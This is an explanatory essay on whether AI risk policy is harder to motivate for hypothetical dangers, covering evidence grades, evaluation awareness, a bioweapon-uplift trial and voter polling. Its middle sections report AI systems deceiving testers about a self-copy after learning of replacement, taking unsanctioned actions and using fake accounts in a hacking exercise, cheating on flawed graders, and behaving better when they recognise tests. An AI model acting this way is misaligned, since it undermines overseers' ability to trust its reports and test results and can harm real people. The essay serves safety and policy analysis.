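# Whether AI risk policy is harder to motivate when the danger is hypothetical

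## What makes a danger hypothetical, and what political will consists of

AI risk policy consists of the laws, standards and public programmes that governments use to try to limit the damage AI does. Some of that damage has already happened. The gravest kinds that researchers warn about, up to human extinction, have not, and people often complain that governments neglect them for that reason. This complaint raises the questions of whether governments are less likely to act on a danger nobody has seen, and whether they would be wrong to hold back.

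When a woman's former partner uses an image generator to put her face into a pornographic video, there is a specific victim and a specific perpetrator, the police can examine the file, and a lawmaker can invite her to testify. Loss of control over a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work, is hypothetical because no superintelligence exists yet. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Everyone would be a victim, so lawmakers have no particular person to call as a witness.

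An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers train it on large amounts of text, images or other data, adjusting the strengths of its internal connections until its outputs improve. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour in advance, so developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it, and new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An example in November 2026 was the model that the American company Anthropic offered in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Before its release, the model solved two open problems in black hole physics, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or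 an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Loss of control over AI matters to policy mainly because some researchers think it could lead to one of these outcomes.

### Five degrees of demonstration

A danger is hypothetical if arguments, forecasts or partial evidence suggest it could cause a harm that it has not yet caused. It can still be real, and even likely. The support for such dangers ranges from a chain of reasoning to an incident that nearly hurt someone, so it helps to grade them by how strong that support is.

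1. A danger is argued when people have given reasons to expect it and little else. Bengio and colleagues mention the possibility that small losses of individual judgement, as people lean on AI for decisions, could accumulate until they damage political and economic institutions. They call this highly speculative and say that methods for measuring it are lacking.
2. A danger is forecast by experts when people with relevant knowledge have estimated its likelihood or size. Mass job loss is an example. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the old ones, while others expect automation to cut employment and wages significantly. Evidence up to late 2025 showed no effect on overall employment.
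3. A danger is shown in a test when researchers produce the behaviour, or a piece of it, under controlled conditions. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told the model Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs and then let it learn that its operators meant to replace it. When a message asked how a copy of the model had reached another server, the model reasoned that vagueness was best and professed not to know.
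4. A danger has occurred without serious damage when the behaviour reaches the world and little comes of it. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts; the institute, which Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes, found no evidence of resulting harm.
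5. A danger has caused serious harm when there are victims. Fraud and sexual deepfakes belong here.

Only the last of these makes a danger no longer hypothetical. The scale measures how far people have demonstrated a danger, not how probable or severe it is, so a grave and likely danger can be near the top of the list and a trivial one at the bottom.

Even a danger that reaches the fifth degree remains open to argument. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-generated scams and intimate images as well documented, but find systematic data on their prevalence and severity limited. There is strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers use AI in cyberattacks, but nobody has established whether AI has made attacks more numerous or more severe overall. News outlets have reported suicides after long exchanges with chatbots, but Bengio and colleagues see no clear evidence that chatbot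 use causes any particular mental health problem. Present harms therefore also require inference about cause and scale, though unlike hypothetical dangers, they provide actual cases to start from.

The grade also depends heavily on how one words the danger. "AI agents sometimes act outside their instructions and affect strangers" reached the fourth degree in July 2026, but "Humanity permanently loses control of AI" did not. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human supervision.) In much of the argument about AI risk, one side quotes the grade of the modest statement while the other quotes that of the sweeping one.

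### Why extinction cannot reach the fifth degree

Most dangers can go from hypothetical to demonstrated while lawmakers are still able to respond. Legislators who doubted that anyone would make sexual deepfakes could wait until people had been harmed and then act, though too late for those victims. They can't wait for the same kind of proof of extinction, because the event that proved the danger would leave no one to respond. Much the same is true of a permanent loss of control, which by definition lawmakers could not reverse.

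The absence of extinction so far is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because the record would be the same if the danger were large but depended on systems that nobody has built yet. Nobody can estimate a rate from past cases the way an insurer does with house fires.

The available evidence consists of partial signs, such as whether models deceive the people testing them, whether they resist replacement, and how long they can work unsupervised. These signs can be observed, but people dispute what they imply about the danger. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. By September Anthropic had raised its own rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers don't intend) from "very low" to "low". Readers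 will differ on whether to be reassured that the rating is still low or concerned that it rose.

Two people can agree on every fact about the July incident and still disagree about what it implies. The incident is weak evidence of extinction risk if misbehaving agents are an ordinary engineering fault that developers can find and repair, but much stronger evidence if the same fault in a much more capable system would be impossible to repair in time. No current test can settle which view is right, because that system does not exist. Policy on existential risk therefore has to rely on evidence that reasonable people interpret differently. This is part of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

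### When the model recognises the test

The third degree seems to provide the strongest evidence available short of an accident. Tests can establish that a model has an ability. For example, Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. A model can hold back in such a test, but it cannot easily fake success. Tests of how a model tends to behave are less reliable because they assume that it acts the same way when tested as it would in use.

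Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised its tests. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness and did not always voice it, so reading the model's written reasoning would miss some of it. For Mythos 5.2, the company used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, those states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

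In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into an illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had almost never cheated on most of a larger set of such tasks, but it did cheat on a more ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. The experiment was small, a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the results are what one would expect if Fable 5.2 behaved well in some tests because it recognised them as tests.

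The problem does not look peculiar to one company. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* argues that we should expect it by default from anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning, which rewards models for succeeding at tasks. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's model Muse Spark showed the highest rates of openly stated test awareness that the testing organisation Apollo had found so far.

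Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is thus evidence about how it behaves when it expects scrutiny, and weaker evidence about anything else. A model may also behave badly in a test because it believes that nothing is at stake, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. At the UK AI Security Institute, they re-created the July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The recommendation seems right, because a system that talks itself into believing its victims are unreal is dangerous outside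 the laboratory too.

Good test results can count as evidence if researchers show that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it. cheema calls the extent to which it does so evaluation invariance, and researchers can measure it, as peralice did crudely with an added line. This answers a sceptic who might object that the rules are rigged because only bad results count, so tests can only raise the alarm. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute, which have studied the same models, still disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

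### When a trial finds no significant difference

A different difficulty arises when researchers test for a danger and don't find it. One of the most discussed AI dangers is that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models score well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but these tests don't measure whether a beginner with a chatbot can do the laboratory work.

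Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that in a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks. Of these, 76 could use only the ordinary internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone, with only safety and basic chatbot training, on tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, and four did in the AI group (5.2%) compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is well within chance.

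Before the trial, subject specialists and forecasters with strong track records predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. They overestimated both rates, and the gap they predicted did not appear. This is a reason for caution about the second degree of demonstration generally, at least where the experts have no earlier trial to calibrate on. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

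AI may still have helped participants in the trial. So few people finished in either group that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample, and they tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, and their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end of that range makes it look improbable that mid-2025 chatbots could turn novices into competent virologists, but the range also includes effects that a biosecurity official would want to know about.

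The trial also does not cover people with training, or models released since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case at the frontier. By September 2026 Anthropic had judged that a newer model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. That judgement came from the company's own tests, not a second trial, and concerned a different kind of user, so it does not contradict the trial's finding. In November Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the higher bar for novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that the company's methods would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

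The danger's grade on the scale applies only to a particular model and kind of user, and it goes out of date. For novices using mid-2025 models, written tests suggested the danger, but the more realistic test did not confirm it. For later models, the case rests on written tests, exercises with experts, and judgement. One trial took eight weeks to run and was published six months later, and by the end of 2026 the models it used were well behind the frontier.

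### Two senses of "motivate"

The claim that hypothetical dangers make policy harder to motivate can mean that they make it harder to justify or harder to get adopted. A case for action can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. If an argument shows that a cheap precaution would probably avert a disaster, it gives good reason to act even if nobody reads it. A forged video of a robot attack might get a bill through parliament without giving any reason for it.

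Demonstration works differently in the two senses. For someone weighing reasons, an incident matters to the extent that it changes their estimate of how likely the danger is, how bad it would be, or what would prevent it. An analyst who already expected agents to misbehave at about the rate they did in July 2026 should therefore barely change their view after the incident. The same incident may still move an audience a great deal, since it supplies a story, people who were affected, and perhaps somebody to blame. Conversely, a technical result that ought to alarm everyone may move nobody because it is reported as a percentage in an appendix.

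Weak evidence can also justify one measure but not another. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) recommends that governments apply safeguards immediately where harms are documented, and that they monitor emerging risks and set thresholds that trigger action. A government that follows this advice will do less about superintelligence than about deepfakes, but that difference does not by itself show a lack of political will.

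The two senses require different evidence. Experiments, polls and the record of past policy can help establish whether people act less on unseen dangers. Whether they should depends on the probabilities, the stakes and the downsides of precautions. A poll showing that voters do not care about extinction is therefore not evidence that extinction is unlikely, and voters may remain indifferent even if there is a sound argument that it is likely.

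### The parts of political will

Political will is the willingness of enough people with power to adopt a policy and accept its burdens. It is more useful to examine its parts separately, though people often treat it as a single thing that a country has or lacks and measure it with whatever poll is available.

Political will on AI risk includes belief, such as a voter's belief that AI could escape human control. Worry is separate, since people often believe alarming things without worrying about them. Issue priority is how high a voter ranks the subject against others, and a worried voter may still rank it well below rent and hospitals when she decides how to vote. Acceptance of trade-offs is whether she would accept more expensive or slower AI products, or her country falling behind a rival, in exchange for safety. Enacted policy is strictly a result of political will rather than a part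 of it, but it is included here because it shows whether the other four had any effect.

Each part of political will can be present without the next. Most polls on AI risk that make headlines measure belief or worry, the two parts that require no sacrifice from the respondent. Not every policy needs all the parts, because officials sometimes follow specialists' advice and adopt rules that hardly any voters have heard of.

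Some AI policies need more political will than others. Process regulation requires developers to document, test, report or disclose, without limiting what they may build. Substantive regulation limits what they may build, release or do. A requirement to publish test results may pass with only mild concern behind it if the legislature has little else to deal with. A halt to training more capable models would need stronger concern, because it would impose large costs on rich companies and their customers. A claim that there is no political will to deal with AI risk is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the policy.

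### Four premises

With these distinctions the common claim, that hypothetical dangers fail to motivate policy, comes apart into four premises.

1. People give less priority to dangers they have not seen.
2. Officials gain less from preventing a disaster than from providing relief after one.
3. Lawmakers ask for evidence that hypothetical dangers cannot supply.
4. A demonstration would supply the will that is missing.

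All four are about getting people to act, and none implies that governments are right to wait. The third does come close to the other sense of "motivate", because a lawmaker who asks for evidence may be asking for a good reason to act, and may be entitled to one.

The three premises bear on different parts of political will. The premise about the public concerns how high people rank the issue, and it could be true even of people who believe in the danger and worry about it. The premise about officials concerns rewards. Voters might care a great deal about a possible disaster and still not thank the minister who prevented it, because they never saw it happen. The premise about lawmakers concerns whether concern becomes law. It would hold only if legislatures apply a standard of proof that argument, forecasts and tests cannot meet, in which case we would expect to find few laws against dangers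 that had not yet hurt anyone.

The premise about demonstration is the one people most often leave unspoken, and it does not follow from the others. Officials might ignore a danger because it is hypothetical and still ignore it after an incident, because the companies concerned are powerful, the remedy is expensive, or attention moves on within a month. The premise matters most for existential risk, where a full demonstration would come too late to be of use. Anyone who expects events to produce the missing political will is therefore relying on a warning shot, an AI incident that reveals a larger danger while doing limited damage. The incident would have to happen early enough, and people would have to see it as a sign of the larger danger rather than as one more fault that somebody has since fixed.

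## Whether people give less priority to dangers they have not seen

Psychologists have given several reasons to expect people to give less priority to dangers they have not seen. They have also given one reason to expect otherwise, which people who complain that nobody cares about AI risk tend not to mention.

### Recall, experience and distance

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Afterwards 80 of the 99 listeners wrongly thought the list had more names from the famous group. The shortcut usually works, since common things are easier to recall, but it works badly for a danger with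 no past examples, such as a superintelligence escaping human control. If people relied on availability alone, they would not believe in such a danger.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help audiences imagine losing control of AI, but also leave them with the impression that this happens only in films. So it isn't obvious whether remembering such films leads people to give the danger more priority or less.

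Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) compared people who read about a risk with people who learned about it by trial. One of their problems offered a choice between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Some participants read those numbers. Others pressed two buttons to see sample outcomes, as often as they liked, before making one choice that counted. Of the readers, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had pressed the buttons. Small samples explain much of the difference, because someone who tries the gamble seven times has about a 48% chance (0.9 to the seventh power) of never seeing the large loss.

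In this work, the participants who had only a written description were the cautious ones, and a run of uneventful tries relaxed the others, so it doesn't show that warnings alone fail to move the public. Most people now have similar uneventful experience with AI, because they have used chatbots to write emails and nothing terrible has followed, and they have also read warnings. Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez (2011) found that people who get both a description of a gamble and repeated feedback from it largely neglect the description. Neglecting warnings in this way is a mistake when the risk is existential, because a clean record so far is only weak evidence of safety.

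Elke Weber, one of Hertwig's co-authors, applied the idea to climate change in a 2006 paper on why global warming "does not scare us (yet)". She argued that worry moves people to act more than calculation does, that worry comes mainly from experience, and that most people knew global warming only as statistics. Someone could therefore accept all the science without worrying. If the same applies to AI, people could believe the risk is real and still not worry enough to act.

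Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman (2010) treat hypotheticality as a kind of psychological distance, along with distance in time, in space and between oneself and other people. In their theory, people think about distant events abstractly, attending to whether a goal is desirable, and about near events concretely, attending to whether it is practical. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people will readily agree that AI ought to be safe, but lose interest when safety has to compete with something closer, like the price of groceries.

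### Dread

Paul Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* fits poorly with the idea that people give less priority to dangers they have not seen. Slovic and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities, and found that two factors explained most of the variation in the ratings. One was dread, which combined catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and a sense that nobody was in control. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more risk people saw in it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

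Nuclear power was the standard example of a danger that people feared without having seen it. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th, below bicycles. Both groups answered before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so they were not reacting to an American reactor disaster. But they had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Trippenbach and colleagues make this point about nuclear weapons to explain how the 1983 television film *The Day After* could move the public even though the war it showed had not happened.

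Extinction from AI would seem to score near the maximum on both of Slovic's qualities, so his work predicts strong public demand for regulating it even though nobody has seen it happen. But his respondents rated hazards singly or ranked them against other hazards, not against everyday concerns such as rent. A person can want strict rules for reactors and never think about reactors when voting, so Slovic's findings can be true even if people give less priority to dangers they have not seen.

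Trippenbach and colleagues add a mechanism that works against dread. They draw on terror management theory to argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so many dismiss a message about extinction soon after noticing it. This is the weakest part of their case. Richard Klein and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce a central finding of that theory across 21 laboratories and failed. If people did push the thought of extinction away, we would also expect few of them to tell pollsters that it concerns them.

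### How many people worry

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were concerned about future AI systems potentially threatening human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Only 11% were not concerned at all. The poll interviewed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, 2026. The question's wording made it easy to express concern, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can truthfully be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The headline 73% therefore measures worry and is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is.

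The timing of Quinnipiac's poll also mattered, because the interviews took place a few weeks after the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. But this kind of worry was not new. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about loss of control at around 60% across various polls.

The same respondents supported action by large margins. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Offered four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar results from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the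 University of Chicago. Of the 2,140 adults it surveyed between September 24 and 28, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, from the lobbying group AI Policy Network, found 81% support for guardrails in closely contested House districts. An advocacy group's poll is somewhat weaker evidence, but this one agrees with the others.

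This is roughly what Slovic would have predicted, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't worry about a danger they know only from description.

When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The question doesn't separate seen dangers from unseen ones, so the result is weak evidence that people give less priority to the unseen. Human misuse includes fraud, which is widespread, and engineered pandemics, which have not happened. Autonomous agents had already affected real people in the July incident at the UK AI Security Institute. The result may simply reflect respondents' lifelong experience of people behaving badly. Survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give clearer support, since their respondents were more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about catastrophe.

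Trends in concern are harder to explain by how visible the danger is. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% for liberals but was 44% for conservatives. Both groups saw the same chatbots over those three years, so visibility alone cannot explain the rise among liberals. Party loyalty is an obvious possible explanation, since a Republican president who favoured the industry was in office for much of that time. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

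### Believers who vote on something else

The most direct evidence comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that *The Argument*, an American magazine, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. The 25% in the title are the voters who thought extinction likely but did not list AI in their top two.

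If 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% expected it without prioritising AI, then about 2% expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction. The other 4% of voters who prioritised AI came from the 73% who did not think extinction likely, a rate of about 5%. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter ranked it as an important issue.

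Because the key number is only 2%, rounding could put the share of believers who prioritised AI anywhere from about 4% to 11%, and the share of everyone else from about 3% to 7%. Believers could have been anywhere from half as likely to three times as likely as everyone else to prioritise AI. Even at 11%, nearly nine in ten people who thought extinction likely considered two other issues more important.

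The calculation also suggests that most of the voters who prioritised AI, about 4 of the 6 percentage points, did so for other reasons, perhaps jobs, data centres or their children's homework. The 6% therefore measures political will on AI in general, and the part that comes from fear of extinction is probably much smaller.

These voters may still care about AI risk. A voter can think that AI will end humanity in two hundred years and reasonably vote on hospitals in the meantime. She may also see no way to vote on AI, since even a grave issue is little help in choosing between candidates if she can't tell them apart on it. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job.

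A less charitable reading is that many of the 27% believe it only weakly. A respondent who has never thought about the matter can tick "likely" with little thought and soon forget the answer. If so, the apparent gap between belief and priority partly reflects weak belief. Finding out would require asking the same people again some months later or offering them bets.

Jain's own explanation is close to the premise, that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see AI affecting their own lives. Jain supports this by noting that voters opposed bans on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. That pattern fits the explanation, but American politicians were promising to protect factory jobs long before chatbots existed, so for manufacturing at least there is another explanation.

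### Why 6% and 35% can both be right

EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, conducted from October 8 to 12, in which 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote. Compared with *The Argument*'s 6% four months earlier, this looks like a sixfold rise, which the September warnings could seem to explain.

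The comparison doesn't work because one question limits respondents to two issues, while the other lets them name every issue that matters to them. With a two-issue limit, the percentages for all the issues can't total more than 200. The AP-NORC survey had no such limit. The five issues that EconoTimes lists from it add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of those five. If every voter in a country thought AI mattered but ranked it third, a "top two" question would put AI at 0% and a "name all that matter" question would put it at 100%.

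Polls about the economy show how much the form of a question can affect the result. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, a Pew Research Center report (Hartig, 2026), found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Less than a month later, on election day, about 4 in 10 voters chose it as the single most important issue, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). The gap probably comes from the different questions, since concern about the economy is unlikely to have fallen that far in so short a time.

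Polls for the news outlet Puck (2026) allow a better comparison because they asked a "top two" question that covers several of the same issues. In April 2026, 3% of voters named AI as the biggest or second biggest issue facing the country. When Puck repeated the question in July, 4% did. The table shows the July figures beside those from October.

| Issue | One of the two biggest issues (Puck, July 2026) | Among the most important issues for one's vote (AP-NORC in EconoTimes, October 2026) | Second figure divided by first |
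|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 45% | 84% | about 2 |
| The economy | 22% | 85% | about 4 |
| Health care | 13% | 69% | about 5 |
| AI | 4% | 35% | about 9 |

More people name each issue when they can choose as many as they like, but AI gains the most. The polls are three months apart, and Puck's covers voters while AP-NORC's covers all adults, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ratios. But they suggest that many people would add AI to a list of issues, and few would put it at the top.

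Other rankings also place AI low. Between October 10 and 12, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words. Inflation came first with 22%, and AI did not get its own category, although education and the media each got one at 0%. The poll took place a month after the September warnings, so any rise in the share of people who put AI first was probably small. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine pollsters find* reports a ranking in which AI came 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance than any other. In a survey of senior congressional aides for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% expected the cost of living to be among voters' three most important issues in November, and 6% expected AI or data centres to be.

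The wording of some of these questions also puts hypothetical dangers at a disadvantage. Puck and The Economist/YouGov both asked about the biggest issue facing the country "today". A voter who takes that word literally will leave out a catastrophe she expects in 2035, even if she worries about it often.

### What happens to dangers people have seen

Low priority for AI is only half the evidence for this claim. People would also have to give more priority to dangers they have seen, and often they don't. In Puck's July poll, 2% of voters named drug abuse as one of the two biggest issues, though overdoses kill tens of thousands of people in the country each year. The environment and climate change got 6%, twenty years after Weber wrote that global warming did not scare people "yet" and after many wildfires. Crime got 8%. AI got 4%, which covers fraud, deepfakes and other harms the technology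 has already caused, so those harms don't get much priority either.

In 2026, AI also had to compete for voters' attention with two concerns that would outrank most issues. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 wanted the same for ending the war with Iran.

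A fairer test would follow one danger before and after it arrives, and abortion comes close. For supporters of abortion rights, losing the constitutional right to abortion was a hypothetical danger until the Supreme Court ended that right in June 2022. Jain compares this with AI, recalling that ending the right was already unpopular, but that polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. This is one analyst's interpretation rather than a before-and-after measurement, but it suggests that an event can move voters when a forecast did not. However, the ruling also gave voters more to decide by handing the question to state legislatures. Abortion no longer seemed a high priority four years later, when only 2% of the voters in Puck's July 2026 poll named it as one of the two biggest issues.

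Data centres may be the closest AI comes to such a case. EconoTimes reports that 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed having one built in their community, and that 30% of voters in a Gallup survey rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. People can see a data centre, but building one is also a local dispute that ends in a planning decision, so visibility is not the only reason it might motivate voters more than the risk of extinction.

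### Testing messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which AI dangers would get people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people across the United States using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random. Each person saw a given message about three times, so each message was seen about 3,500 times in total.

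This method, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important, so it is closer to a "top two" question than to a list from which they can choose as many items as they like. A message scores well if people often choose it as the best of four and rarely as the worst, and a score near zero means they chose it as best and worst about equally often.

Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction were modestly persuasive. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It was worst or second worst for most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their results when they call it the lowest-performing theme across all demographics.

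They conclude that people give concrete, lived risks priority over abstract ones. The ranking supports this less than it seems to. Mass job loss from AI ranked first, though it was still only a forecast at the time of the survey. Mental health ranked low, despite real cases involving named people and lawsuits. Weapons of mass destruction built with AI's help had hurt nobody, but they ranked above both mental health and inequality. If respondents had given priority to dangers that had already happened, the order should have been different. They seem to have favoured dangers they could imagine happening to themselves or their families, whether or not these had happened to anyone.

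Wording also had some influence. One mental health message, a first-person statement that an AI therapist had left the speaker doubting what was real, lowered its theme's average, which was about zero without it. Each theme had only three messages, so three sentences about extinction by a different writer might have done better, though probably not well enough to beat the messages about jobs.

The scores also only compare the six themes with one another, so they don't show how many people any theme persuaded. Even the theme that came last may have persuaded many. To measure a message's effect, researchers would need to compare people who read it with people who read no message, and count how many in each group signed the petition. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues ran hint at the problem. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected this to politics, and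 thought it was up to them to retrain.

The researchers wanted their work to lead to a campaign. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Its partners were Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank whose summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*, describes the goal as creating "policy demand". The researchers have an interest in finding that some message works, but no obvious interest in finding that messages about extinction don't, since they believe in the danger themselves and write that early warnings about it moved them to act. This makes their finding about extinction messages more credible than it would be from people who think the subject is a distraction.

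They also offer some evidence about behaviour. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through a series of prominent warnings from 2023 onwards, including open letters from famous scientists. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The availability heuristic would lead us to expect one identifiable victim to prompt more searches than expert warnings, although people who search for a phrase may not vote on the issue.

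### Belief, worry or priority

Most Americans are concerned about the danger from AI, but few give it priority. Around three-quarters say that a threat to human survival from AI concerns them, and a similar or larger share support rules to contain it, but between 3% and 6% put AI among their top two issues. About a quarter think extinction from AI is likely, and convincing more people of this might not raise its priority much by itself. If every voter in *The Argument*'s poll had thought extinction likely, and had prioritised AI at the same rate as the voters who already thought so, the share prioritising it would have risen from 6% to about 7%.

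That arithmetic assumes new believers would be like the existing ones, and someone convinced by an actual catastrophe might be very different from someone who ticked a box on a survey. But it should worry campaigners who plan to persuade more people that the danger is real, because many people already say in surveys that they believe this, yet they vote on the cost of living.

Jain's account of the abortion ruling and the searches after Raine's death suggest that people give a danger more priority once it has produced an event. But drug abuse and climate change rank low even though their harms are visible, which suggests that being unseen is only part of the reason AI ranks low, and perhaps not the larger part. Voters prioritize only two or three issues, so most dangers are left out, whether seen or unseen. In 2026, it would probably have been hard to get voters to prioritize a danger that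 did not affect household budgets, even if it had known victims.

Some kinds of policy are still possible when voters give the issue low priority. A legislator who backs safety standards is unlikely to lose many votes, since 86% of voters say they agree, but few will vote for her because of it. Companies that oppose the rules will remember how she voted. Voter support of this kind is probably enough to pass process regulation that nobody fights hard, but not a halt to training.

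## Whether voters reward officials for prevention

One argument is that voters reward officials for relief after a disaster but overlook those who prevent one, so officials put their effort into relief. By this argument, a legislator who backs AI safety rules can expect few votes for it. AI has not yet caused a disaster that called for a large relief effort, so the evidence comes from floods, hurricanes, wildfires and epidemics, and parts of the analogy to AI are weak.

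### Votes for relief but not for levees

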